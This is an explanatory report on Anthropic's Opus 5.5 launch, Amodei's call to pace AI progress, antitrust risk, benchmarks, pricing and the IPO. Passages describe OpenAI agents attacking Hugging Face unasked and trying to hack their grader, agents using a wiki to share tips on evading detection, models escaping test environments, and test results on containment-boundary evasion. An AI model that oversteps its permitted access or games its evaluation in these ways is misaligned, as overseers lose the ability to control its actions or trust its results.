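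Ramp found much less use of open models among ordinary businesses. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that 6.4% of the companies paying for AI used services that offer open models, up from 6.1% a month earlier. Ramp considers this figure an overestimate because the same services also sell closed models. But it could also miss companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, since they have no token bill for Ramp to see.

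Businesses were saving money mainly by choosing cheaper models from the same American developers. The top models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September, while the share of cheaper models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet grew. Some companies had made a cheaper model the default for all their staff. The average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI had both cut their prices.

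Open models may have helped force those cuts. In *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, Kharazian had found no visible effect of Chinese models on the number of businesses paying Anthropic or OpenAI, and thought this helped explain why neither had yet made broad price cuts. By September both were cutting prices, but competition between them could explain this equally well.

Ramp also reported that the heaviest spenders had cut back by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee. It warned that late transactions could change the August figure, and later raised it to $8,568, above the original $7,976 baseline. The fall in prices is better established than any fall in business spending.

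### Meta's plan to use Claude less

Reuters' sources said Meta wanted to use Claude less as it developed more of its own AI. They did not say how much Meta was spending or how soon it would cut back, and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Meta's plan does not seem to have had anything to do with Astra. Meta develops its own AI models, and once they are good enough it has reason to stop paying a competitor, even if Claude is still somewhat better. A new Claude model might delay that decision but would not remove the reason for it. Few of Anthropic's customers can build a frontier model, so we can infer little from Meta's plan about what a bank or a hospital would do. The largest technology companies are the exception. Because so much of Anthropic's revenue comes from its heaviest users, losing even a few of these companies could cost it more than many small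 businesses switching to Astra.

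## What slowdown had Amodei called for, and would a new release go against it?

Anthropic had commercial reasons to release a new model in September 2026, as Astra was selling well and some investors were nervous. But on 12 September its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

Amodei's request was about how quickly models become more capable, and a company can release models often without making each one much more capable than the last. News reports often described it as a call for fewer or slower releases, which would make a launch ten days later look like plain hypocrisy. According to the Reuters story, as printed in The Straits Times, Amodei wanted the industry to slow "the pace of releasing new capabilities". Gibson (2026) wrote in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*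 that Amodei wanted companies to slow their "rollout of increasingly powerful tools".

### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

Amodei had not always favored slowing AI. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own, or deceive and cheat to a significant degree. Studying their dangers, he wrote, was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can do these things, so researchers can now study how they go wrong. Amodei believed an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

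Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their more capable successors. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly for this reason, and that progress could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results. 夕小瑶科技说 cited figures that Anthropic published a few days after the essay. In August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that a person set the goal and supervised while Claude did most of the work. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

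These figures show how much of the work AI was doing, not how much faster the work was going. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which reports on that model's tests and risks, says the company's internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development for a sustained period. AI could speed up research a good deal without doubling its pace, and Amodei was writing about the whole industry. Still, Anthropic's own measurements support "drastically faster" less than a reader of the essay might expect.

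Amodei's other reason was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July. A large group of its AI agents had worked together to break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and the attacks had nothing to do with their task. Amodei wrote that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and that the group also tried to hack the system that graded its work. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents took over a German programming wiki. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to swap tips on avoiding restrictions and detection.

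The Hugging Face attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried about what a more capable swarm might do if it behaved equally badly. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be between March and September 2027. He did not put a probability on this, and it depends on AI becoming much more capable without becoming much better behaved.

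Amodei acknowledged that incidents similar to OpenAI's, but less severe, had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere. He said every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. One could reasonably judge Anthropic's next launch by that standard.

### Three steps, one of them in force

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order.

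| Step | What it involves | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside safety testers get continuing, employee-like access to each leading AI company | Each company; Anthropic committed itself at once |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Competing companies, with government support for the parts that raise legal problems |
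| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Governments, which would also need ways to check compliance |

The evaluators are supposed to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Nolan reported that evaluators at Anthropic would have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's explanation of why this matters: Anthropic's published safety documents already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

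Evaluators could confirm that a company was keeping to a limit on the pace of progress, but the limit itself was part of the second step, which needed Anthropic's competitors to agree. Amodei's summary of the three steps does not specify how much slower progress should be. So when Reuters published its story, Amodei had committed Anthropic in the essay to admitting outside testers, but not to any particular delay or limit on the next Claude model. In November he wrote a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he revealed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

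Amodei had also ruled out the strictest reading of the September essay in advance, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. Companies could still release models that met this condition. But "adequate" is vague, and until the evaluators are in place, each company decides for itself how much time is adequate.

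The plan also fits poorly with Amodei's own forecast. If a swarm could threaten the whole internet within a year, there was little time to change American law, let alone reach an agreement with China. The only step likely to be in place by then was the one that does not limit speed. Downes (2026) made a more general version of this criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a short commentary with the same title as the essay. He was not convinced that the proposed measures address the danger, which he saw as the core question.

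### What rivals and critics said

OpenAI's Sam Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," in a post reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Reece, who preferred OpenAI's products, thought the agreement "feels big" because the two men agree on so little.

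Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that highly capable AI is more dangerous to humanity than nuclear weapons. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, also responded in agreement, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Altman agreed in general terms, but his reply made one firm commitment, on evaluators, and none on how fast OpenAI would improve its models. Gibson reported that Altman had told employees the company was considering slowing development, and that OpenAI had delayed Astra's launch to strengthen its safeguards. But both companies called for a slower race just after putting their best models on sale. OpenAI released Astra nine days before Altman's reply, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 eleven days before the essay.

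Dave Karpf, who has written for years about the manifestos of technology executives, believed that Amodei's concern was genuine. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". By contrast, Kitson reported that Altman had ruled out an OpenAI listing in 2026 and had given safety as the main reason, though OpenAI may well have had financial reasons too.

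Karpf also doubted that the evaluators would restrain Anthropic. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and listen to them because the government can impose heavy fines, and that neither would be true of Anthropic's evaluators. If they earned much less than the employees beside them, he expected them to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the industry paid them as well as its own staff, they would depend on the companies they were judging. Karpf thought they were more likely to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

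He objected that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company could revise any part that got in its way. The first point is a weak criticism of Amodei, since a good safety rule might also suit the company that already follows it. The second is more serious, because Anthropic made the commitment on evaluators voluntarily and could withdraw it in the same way.

Some of the criticism came from inside the industry. The week the essay came out, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety lead still at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Amodei's proposal is moderate by comparison, and someone who shares Coxon's view would object to the next Claude model no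 matter how Anthropic had paced it.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

The obvious way for AI companies to end their race is to agree to slow down, but in the United States this may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The usual example is price-fixing, but customers can also lose out if competitors agree to improve their products more slowly. Anthropic can delay a model on its own without breaking this rule, but if it and OpenAI agreed to delay their models, a court could treat the agreement as collusion.

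A good motive may not be a sufficient defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not allow a defense that competition itself is harmful. Competitors can often lawfully agree on technical safety standards, but agreeing to limit how fast their products improve is much riskier legally.

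Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated the companies' discussions, or at least issued "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days after the essay, Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

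Consumers sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI development on 18 September, the day of the Reuters story. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four people had filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in Northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The plaintiffs, from Florida and California according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, pay for AI subscriptions and argue that slower progress would make them less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement, on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country.

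Their case rests on press reports and the executives' own statements; they have no leaked emails or inside witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. This puts a cautious executive in a difficult position, since asking whether a conversation is legal is then treated as evidence that it was illegal.

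Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' most useful evidence, because it shows that the companies were talking privately as well as posting on social media. But talks about safety are not an agreement to improve products more slowly, and none of the executives had publicly named a limit the companies had accepted. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior employees of several AI companies. According to Substack writer Vanderpool, the employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort. The statement is weak evidence of a private deal, especially since the plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

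The Reuters story complicates the lawsuit. On the day the plaintiffs accused Anthropic of conspiring to slow down, three people told reporters that it might launch a model to catch up with one of the alleged conspirators. The plaintiffs could reply that an agreement can be illegal before anyone acts on it. To win damages, though, they would have to show that it had harmed them, which may be hard because subscribers were getting new models every few weeks. By 3 October, no court had certified the class and there was nothing for subscribers to claim (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

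Amodei's plan depended on a lawful way for the companies to delay releases together, which did not yet exist. They had little prospect of a waiver in September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, and President Trump rejected the executives' calls for regulation. Anthropic could therefore hold back its next model alone, or take the legal risk of agreeing a delay with OpenAI.

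### The charge of contradiction

Several writers thought a launch would clash with the essay. On 21 September 夕小瑶科技说 wrote that Anthropic's words and actions were going in different directions, with a safety initiative on one side and commercial pressure on the other. Kitson called the timing of a possible launch "contradictory". Hsiao expected the next few weeks to show whether Anthropic would compromise on competing or on caution. Karpf's article came out the day before the Reuters story, so he was not writing about a new model, but he made a similar complaint about the IPO, that Amodei is worried but not enough to give up anything commercially important.

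Parts of the essay support this charge. Amodei warned that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks more acute, and wrote that Anthropic tries to put "prudence over profit". A company that launches a model because its rival's is selling well is responding to those incentives. The launch also gives the rival a reason to release its next model sooner, even if both companies would prefer a slower race.

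The charge of racing depends on Anthropic's motive, which is the least certain part of the Reuters story. If Anthropic would have released the same model on the same day without Astra, it was not racing in the sense Amodei warned about.

On the other side, when Opus 5.5 was released, 李 argued in *Anthropic呼吁放慢开发后首次上新* that Amodei wanted the speed of AI development to match safety measures and had not asked anyone to stop developing models. This is a fair reading of Amodei's text. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and he never promised that Anthropic would slow down alone and accept the losses.

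Anthropic had already explained why it thought pausing alone would achieve little. In a passage Downes quoted from the newsletter The Deep View, the company said that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. A company that falls behind also has less money for safety research and less influence over the standards its competitors adopt. If the new front-runner is less careful, the pause might even leave the world worse off.

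The argument is reasonable but also very convenient. OpenAI could use it to justify Astra, and Google its next Gemini model. If every company waits for the others, nobody slows down, which is why Amodei wanted coordination. The argument is also stronger against a long pause than a short delay. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in revenue, and a few extra weeks of testing would hardly have threatened its place in the industry. If it couldn't delay even that long, Amodei's hope of showing that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially" was doubtful.

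### Training, releasing and cutting the price

Whether a launch goes against Amodei's essay also depends on whether the company is training a more capable model, selling one, or offering similar ability at a lower price, because these have different effects on the risks that worried him.

Training matters most to his argument because a developer can use a new model to help build the next one without releasing it. Holding back a release therefore does not stop recursive self-improvement. Testing can be dangerous too. 李 noted that several AI companies had recently reported models breaking out of isolated test environments and reaching real systems. A company that trained ever stronger models and sold none of them would still go against the spirit of the essay, although keeping a strong model off the market, as Anthropic planned to do with its internal Model 2, protects the public from people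 who would misuse it.

Releasing a finished model gives far more people access to it, including hackers, without making it more capable. The release also brings in money for the next round of training and puts pressure on competitors. With good safeguards, the direct danger to the public may be small, as Anthropic evidently believed when it released Fable. But the competitive pressure remains, because OpenAI's customers will compare the new Claude model with Astra however safe the Claude model is.

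A cheaper model of similar ability looks like the easiest release to defend, because it may let a company win back customers without advancing the frontier. But lower prices increase the amount of AI in use. If a model costs 40% less to run, the same budget pays for about two-thirds more work. For someone worried about swarms of agents, the number of agents a budget can buy matters as well as how clever each one is.

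Opus 5.5 nearly fit this case. Anthropic said it matched Fable 5.1 on most work and cost 40% less to run than Opus 5. But the company also rated it as equal to or slightly better than Mythos 5.1 at AI research. That ability drives recursive self-improvement, the area where Amodei most wanted restraint.

Outside evaluators tested the model before release, as Amodei's essay required. They were also supposed to examine the training itself, but had less opportunity to do so. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators only ten days before Opus 5.5 went on sale, when most of the training must already have been over.

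## What did Anthropic release four days after the report?

On Tuesday, 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the first model in a new Claude 5.5 family. Anthropic said it matched Fable 5.1 on most work and cost 40% less to run than Opus 5. The company also said this was its first release since Amodei's call for pacing. According to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic called the model its most powerful to date.

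Matching Fable 5.1 at a lower price is different from being the most powerful model to date. The evidence partly supports each claim.

### How it scored against Fable 5.1 and Astra

The table compares the scores Anthropic published for Opus 5.5, as Riley reported them, with those of its main rivals. The Astra scores and most of those for the older Claude models come from OpenAI's announcement of Astra earlier in the month.

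| Test | Subject | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming | 66.4% | 55.8% | 57.9% | 52.6% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 40% | 31.4% | 41.4% | 26.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific research | 58.7% | 52.6% | 64.6% | 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert knowledge | 67.7% | 65.0% | 57.2% | 63.6% |

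Anthropic published results from nine tests. By 李's count, Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in seven of them, including all three programming tests. Astra stayed ahead in business workflows and scientific research, but it led Opus 5.5 by much less than it had led Opus 5. The gap shrank from 14.5 points to 1.4 on AutomationBench and from about 36 points to 6 on the science test.

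On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Opus 5.5 scored 1846 and Opus 5 scored 1708. These scores are Elo ratings, like those used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a 138-point gap means that Opus 5.5 should produce the better work in about 69% of direct comparisons.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which compiles the Intelligence Index, provides the best independent check. Its *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* ranks the model first of 212, with a score of 58. 李 reported that Fable 5.1 and Astra both scored 53.

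In OpenAI's comparison earlier that month, Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on the same index and Astra 61.2. Both scores later fell, almost certainly because Artificial Analysis revised the index, since it marks several of the tests as new or updated. Fable's 4.5-point lead over Astra disappeared in the process, so Opus 5.5's five-point lead may also depend a good deal on which tests the firm includes.

Anthropic also said that in a longer job, Opus 5.5 rewrote HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, from one programming language into another in nine and a half hours, and that this cost 51% less than with Fable 5.1. In another of Anthropic's examples, Opus 5.5 was asked to make every page of a web application load faster and succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, whereas Opus 5 made smaller improvements and changed how the application behaved.

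The most striking example was a test of research on company earnings, in which a report had to get its figures and quotations right. Opus 5.5 passed with 16 of its 18 reports, while Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 passed with none. But all-or-nothing tests like this can make a modest improvement look enormous. If a report contains 100 figures and quotations and fails if any of them is wrong, a model that gets 97% of them right will produce a perfect report about 5% of the time, or roughly one in 18, while a model that gets 99.9% right will do so about 90% of the time, or roughly 16 in 18. The difference is still very valuable to a financial analyst, who would have to check all of a report that had three wrong numbers.

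In *Both Columns, One Vendor*, Maier (2026) objected that nobody outside Anthropic can check the figures on the launch page. He called the page clear and specific and didn't accuse the company of dishonesty, but he complained that Anthropic runs both the old model and the new one and decides what customers can observe about either. His objection is fair for the examples of long jobs and the claim about running costs, but weaker for the overall ranking, which Artificial Analysis measured itself.

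### Where the 40% saving comes from

Opus 5.5 is a fifth cheaper per token than Opus 5, at $4 per million for input and $20 per million for output. For a job to cost 40% less, which is Anthropic's figure, the model must also use about a quarter fewer tokens, because 0.8 of the price times 0.75 of the tokens is 0.6 of the cost. The programming job that cost $1.50 on Opus 5 would then cost $0.90 on Opus 5.5.

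The reduction in tokens may be smaller than that, because Anthropic cut one price much more than the others. An AI agent on a long job repeatedly sends the model the same text, and the model reads most of it from a cache at a reduced price. Franzen reported that Anthropic lowered this price from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens, a cut of 60%.

A job with a million cached tokens, 100,000 new input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $1.50 on Opus 5, or 50 cents for each of the three parts. On Opus 5.5 the same tokens cost $1.00, a third less. If the model also used 10% fewer tokens, the saving would reach 40%. For customers who run long agent jobs, more of the saving may therefore come from lower prices than from the model's efficiency.

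The saving also depends on a setting called effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Customers pay for that reasoning as output tokens. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the 40% saving holds at the default setting, but that the new model costs more than the old one at maximum effort. Ignoring the cache, that can happen only if the new model uses over 25% more tokens, since 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

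Artificial Analysis tested the model at maximum effort, so its first place in the ranking and the 40% saving come from different settings, and a company should not expect both on the same job. In the tests, Opus 5.5 produced 260 million output tokens, compared with a median of 88 million for similar models. The run cost $8,708, or $5.98 per task, including about $5,200 for output.

Opus 5.5 also writes over 30% faster than Opus 5, and customers can pay double the normal price for a faster mode. Monthly subscribers got higher usage limits on several plans and could reset their limit once, at a time they chose.

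### OpenAI halved its prices the same day

OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, shortly after Opus 5.5. Riley put the interval at minutes, but Willison put it at about an hour in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and a new price war* (2026). The times on the first news stories fit Willison's estimate better. OpenAI trained both models with methods similar to Astra's. Sol is for everyday programming and agent work, and Luna is for simple, high-volume work such as summarizing documents.

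The table shows the prices after both launches, in dollars per million tokens, and the cost of the example job above (a million cached tokens, 100,000 new ones and 20,000 output tokens). The job costs assume that every model needs the same number of tokens, though in practice the number varies.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.03 |
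| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $0.40 | $20 | $1.20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 | $1.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $0.25 | $50 | $2.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 | $3.00 |

Anthropic had set the same input and output prices for Opus 5.5 as OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, until then its main model below Astra. The match may have been deliberate, but it lasted only about an hour, until Sol's successor came out at half the price. The two companies charge the same for cached text, which narrows the difference on long jobs.

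OpenAI must have had its two models ready, since it could not have trained them in an hour, but it could have chosen the release day and prices much later. Posts on X had given the release day and exact prices of Opus 5.5 by about 21 September, and OpenAI's staff could have seen them. Musk's SpaceXAI was cutting prices too. It had released Grok 4.7 the day before at $2 for input and $6 for output.

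OpenAI compared its new models with Claude, but mostly with versions that Anthropic had just replaced or was about to replace. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), Sol beat Opus 5 on AutomationBench at 9% of the cost per task. On the programming test DeepSWE, it came within 1.1 points of Fable 5 at about 80% lower cost. The AutomationBench comparison was out of date when OpenAI published it, because Opus 5.5 scored 13 points higher than Opus 5 on that test and cost less to run.

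It is less clear whether Sol and Luna were more capable than the models they replaced. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*, wrote that both scored higher on tests than their predecessors but were weaker than Astra. But Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) reported that the one independent measurement available at launch showed no gain in capability, and a slight decline for Luna. On that evidence, customers mainly got a large price cut. The size of the cut is also debatable, because OpenAI measured it against a promotional price for GPT-5.6 that was due to rise by 25% in November.

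In *What AI slowdown?*, Nolan (2026) called the two launches a price war and asked whether they were a race to the bottom. Amodei had used the phrase "race to the bottom" about safety ten days earlier.

### What Anthropic's safety tests found

Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated behavioral audit, which puts the model through roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios and scores its behavior. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model it had tested. It had widened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, situations modeled on real incidents, and impossible tasks. Impossible tasks are useful because a model under pressure to succeed may fake a result or break a rule rather than admit failure.

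Opus 5.5 tried to get around containment boundaries 85% less often than Opus 5. These boundaries are the limits that people set on an agent, such as which computers it may reach. OpenAI's agents had crossed such limits in the Hugging Face attack. An 85% reduction is large, but it doesn't give the actual rate of attempts. If Opus 5 tried to get past its limits in 100 of every 10,000 tasks, Opus 5.5 would do so in 15. If the lower cost led customers to give it two-thirds more work, there would be 25 attempts for every 100 before, which is still a big improvement.

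The figure doesn't show whether Claude had caught up with Astra, which had caused far fewer harmful or unintended outcomes than Opus 5 in OpenAI's own test. Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests, so their results can't be compared directly.

Anthropic also reported that Opus 5.5 was less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse, and better than Opus 5 at resisting prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping an AI agent will obey them.

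Anthropic wrote in the system card that Opus 5.5 had regressed in long conversations involving requests about tracking, surveillance and influence operations, though it had improved on those about biological weapons. It was also slightly more likely than Opus 5 to give a harmful answer to a single question, mainly about illegal drugs. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards in customers' versions, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also the most likely to help with legitimate security work, so a general tendency to help probably explains both results.

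Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded the restricted Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in the system card, so the version on sale relies heavily on its filters. Anthropic passes most cybersecurity requests to the older, weaker Opus 4.8, and restricts high-risk biology unless a customer has gone through a verification program. It acknowledged that it had temporarily set the cybersecurity filters wider than it would like, so they block some harmless requests. Much of the improvement in Opus 5.5 is therefore unavailable to companies that want to use Claude to test their own defenses.

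### What METR and Frontier Design contributed

METR measures how well AI models handle long and difficult tasks. METR (2026) says it had access to Opus 5.5 over ten business days through the API, the interface developers use to send requests to a model. It used five tasks, including a version of a contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another that tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

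METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Anthropic itself said Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its researchers and engineers. According to the system card, the findings from external testing were consistent with this.

That is a narrower assurance than "tested by outside evaluators" might suggest. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, so the claims about better behavior depend on Anthropic's own audit. It also did not check whether Anthropic had complied with the risk thresholds in its policies. Testing a finished model can help answer METR's first question. But the second is about what happened inside Anthropic, and an outside group must depend largely on what the company tells it about that.

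METR took no payment for the work. It drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. This is a reasonable way to catch errors and protect confidential information, but it also gives the company a say in how the evaluator describes its product. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposed would not face that kind of control.

Anthropic named Frontier Design as the other tester, but its introduction to the model doesn't describe what the group examined, how long it had or what it found. Frontier Design's involvement is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

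### A more capable model or a cheaper one?

The size of the advance depends on the older model used for comparison. For a business that used Opus 5, it was large. The new model doubled Opus 5's science score, raised the programming score by nearly 14 points and cost less.

Opus 5.5 was a much smaller advance over Mythos 5.1, the best model Anthropic already had. In AI research, it was equal to or slightly better than Mythos 5.1. On chemical and biological weapons, the two models differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 kept several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5.1 could not help create new kinds of weapon. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior as low, the same as in August.

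The case for a real advance is strongest in programming, where Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 by more than 10 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But a high score on that test does not reliably indicate overall ability. Six days later, Anthropic released a smaller model, Sonnet 5.5, at half the price. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it scored 70.6% on the same test, four points above Opus 5.5 and up from 10.3% for the previous Sonnet. Anthropic still recommended Opus 5.5 for complex work that needs careful judgment.

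Opus 5.5 mostly offered ability that Anthropic had been selling since 1 September, but at 40% of Fable 5.1's price per token. It was also modestly better in some areas. The description "most powerful to date" was probably accurate, but only by a small margin. The lower price did more than the added ability to make Claude competitive.

### Was this the model in the Reuters report?

It probably was, though nobody seems to have confirmed it publicly.

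The timing suggests that the release and the report are connected, and METR's account strengthens the case. If METR had the model for ten business days before 22 September, it must have received it by about 8 September, allowing for Labor Day. So when one of the sources told Reuters that Anthropic was evaluating its next model's safety, outsiders were still testing Opus 5.5 or had just finished. The model also suited the purpose the sources described, since it narrowed Astra's lead in business workflows and undercut Astra's price.

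The word "considering" fits less well. By 18 September, outside testers were working on the model or had finished, and Anthropic must have been preparing to sell it through three large cloud companies. Executives at Box and GitHub, two of its business customers, had tried the model and given quotes for the launch. A company this far along has usually decided to release its product. The sources may have been describing discussions from a week or two earlier, or may not have known how close the launch was.

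The sources may have meant something else. Sonnet 5.5 came out ten days after the report, and Anthropic was also planning a Haiku 5.5. A small, cheap model seems an unlikely answer to Astra, but the sources could have meant the 5.5 family as a whole. They could also have meant the rumored successor to Fable, which would have competed more directly with OpenAI's best model. Opus 5.5 coming out first doesn't rule this out.

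Even if the sources did mean Opus 5.5, Anthropic had reasons to release it unrelated to OpenAI, and may simply have been fixing problems that annoyed its customers. Maier recalls that within a week of Opus 5's launch in July, users were complaining that it buried its answers in explanation and rewrote large sections of code to fix small bugs. Opus 5.5 addresses these complaints. Box found its answers 40% less wordy with no loss of accuracy, and GitHub said it solved more programming tasks than Opus 5 in less than half the steps.

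Anthropic had done much the same in the spring, when users criticized Opus 4.7 for refusing too many requests and Opus 4.8 soon replaced it. In July, Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026) described an industry-wide shift from major launches to frequent, quick improvements in ability, cost and speed.

METR was testing Opus 5.5 within about three business days of Astra's first release, so Anthropic must have built the model before it could see how Astra was selling. Only the price and release date could have been a response to OpenAI.

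## Why would a launch before the listing matter, and what became of the listing?

Anthropic was eight weeks away from selling shares, so it may have chosen the price and release date of Opus 5.5 with both investors and OpenAI in mind. On 18 November it priced the shares at $83 each, above the range it had first proposed. They began trading the next day, after the largest IPO in history.

### How a new model can change the share price

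Investors pay for profits they expect years from now. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic was projecting revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. That is about three times its July run rate, so sales would have to grow by about three-quarters each year until then. Anthropic had recently grown much faster than that, but it could hardly reach the target if business customers kept switching to OpenAI for a year.

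Small changes in such a forecast can change the company's valuation by tens of billions of dollars. The final price of $83 per share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, nearly eight times its projected 2028 revenue, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. If a well-received model led investors to raise their 2028 forecast by 5%, or about $10 billion, and they still paid the same multiple, the company would be worth about $75 billion more, or roughly $4 per share. It would then raise an extra $4 billion for every billion shares it sold.

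A model that customers are already using is better evidence for a forecast than a promised one. Opus 5.5 came out seven weeks before the roadshow, so investors could see several weeks of spending data before deciding how many shares to order. The gap also left time for problems to appear before the roadshow began. If Anthropic had suspended the model during the roadshow, as it did with Fable 5 in June, it might have had to correct its prospectus or postpone the sale.

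Many investors expected the leading developers to keep overtaking one another, so they mainly needed to see that Anthropic could keep up, not that Opus 5.5 could beat Astra at everything. Opus 5.5, a strong new model, went on sale 19 days after Astra came out.

But a launch can also make the accounts look worse. A customer who moved the same work from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would pay Anthropic 40% less, so the company would need about two-thirds more work from that customer to earn the same revenue. If the new model is also cheaper to run, Anthropic's profits may hold up better than its revenue. Still, investors who wanted early profits had reason to ask whether a price war with OpenAI was a good use of their money.

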